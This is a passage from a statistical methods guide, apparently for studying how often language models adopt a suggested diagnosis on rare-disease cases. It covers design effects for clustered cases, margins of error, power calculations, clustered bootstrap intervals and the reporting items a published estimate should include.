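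Random error in entropy also flattens the slope. The researcher can use the two sets of 50 answers to estimate by how much. If the entropies from the two sets correlate at 0.8 across cases, the slope estimated from one set will be roughly 0.8 times the true slope, and dividing it by 0.8 approximately corrects it.

### How many cases the study needs

A researcher learns less from two cases of Fabry disease than from one case each of two different diseases, because a model that knows nothing about Fabry disease will probably struggle with both Fabry cases. The within-disease correlation measures how similar a model's results are on cases of the same disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the variance between diseases divided by the total variance. A mixed-effects regression can estimate it, as *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* did for patients grouped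 by doctor or practice.

Dividing the number of cases by the "design effect" shows how many independent cases they are worth:

design effect = 1 + (cases per disease − 1) × within-disease correlation

With 300 cases from 100 diseases and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The 300 cases are therefore worth about 188 independent ones. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p, based on n independent cases, is:

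margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For an adoption rate of 24%, this gives a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. With 300 different diseases, the margin would be just under 5 points. Adding more cases of the same 100 diseases helps less and less, since they can never give more precision than about 333 independent cases (100 ÷ 0.3).

The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and the true figure could be higher. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations among students in the same class or seminar between 0 and 0.20. Jiang and colleagues estimated higher correlations, 0.55 and 0.70, for the accuracy of diagnoses on ultra-rare cases, which made their 939 cases worth only about 270 to 320 independent ones. Adoption may vary less between diseases than accuracy does. At a correlation of 0.6, the margin in the example would be about 7 points. The researcher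 could estimate the correlation in a small pilot study before deciding how many cases to collect.

Ignoring the grouping makes results look more precise than they are. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an estimate that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

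#### Detecting a difference

A study that only needs to show that two rates differ can use a standard formula from Naqvi and colleagues. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent cases in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing adoption rates of 18% and 24% requires about 720 cases per group. The design effect of 1.6 raises this to about 1,150, or about 384 rare diseases with three cases each. That would be hard to achieve because only 372 of the 780 diseases in Phenopacket Store have a documented prevalence, and models may have read many of its case reports.

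Comparing certain and uncertain cases directly requires a much smaller sample. For adoption rates of 15% and 30%, the formula gives about 118 independent cases per group, or about 190 with the same design effect. A study of a few hundred rare cases could therefore have a reasonable chance of showing that uncertainty affects adoption, but little chance of showing that rare cases have a higher adoption rate.

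Naqvi and colleagues warn that a study designed only to detect an effect will usually leave its size very uncertain. With 300 rare cases and one answer per case, the 95% interval for the attributable share of 37.5% would run from about 9% to 66%. Narrowing that interval to ten points either way would take about 2,400 cases. Several answers per case would reduce these numbers somewhat.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software for many of these calculations. The software can find an interval by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random, recalculating the result each time and measuring how much the results vary. For this study, each group would be a disease with all its cases and answers.

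The software can also correct for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas used it on the published scores of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were small enough to be due to chance. Researchers with only a few hundred cases should therefore be cautious about ranking models by how readily they adopt suggestions.

### What a published estimate should report

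- The exact model, its temperature and reasoning setting, and the date when its training text ends.
- The number of cases and diseases in each group, the definition of "rare", and how many cases appeared in print before that date.
- The exact wording of the suggestion, its place in the conversation, and the rule for deciding that two names mean the same disease.
- Entropy and accuracy without a suggestion, and what the model could say about each disease when asked by name.
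- Adoption and excess adoption, separately for right, plausible wrong and implausible wrong suggestions.
- The attributable share, with the number of answers behind each judgement that the model was "certain".
- The change in the odds of the suggested diagnosis, and the slope of adoption per bit of entropy.
- A 95% interval for every estimate that allows for several cases of the same disease.
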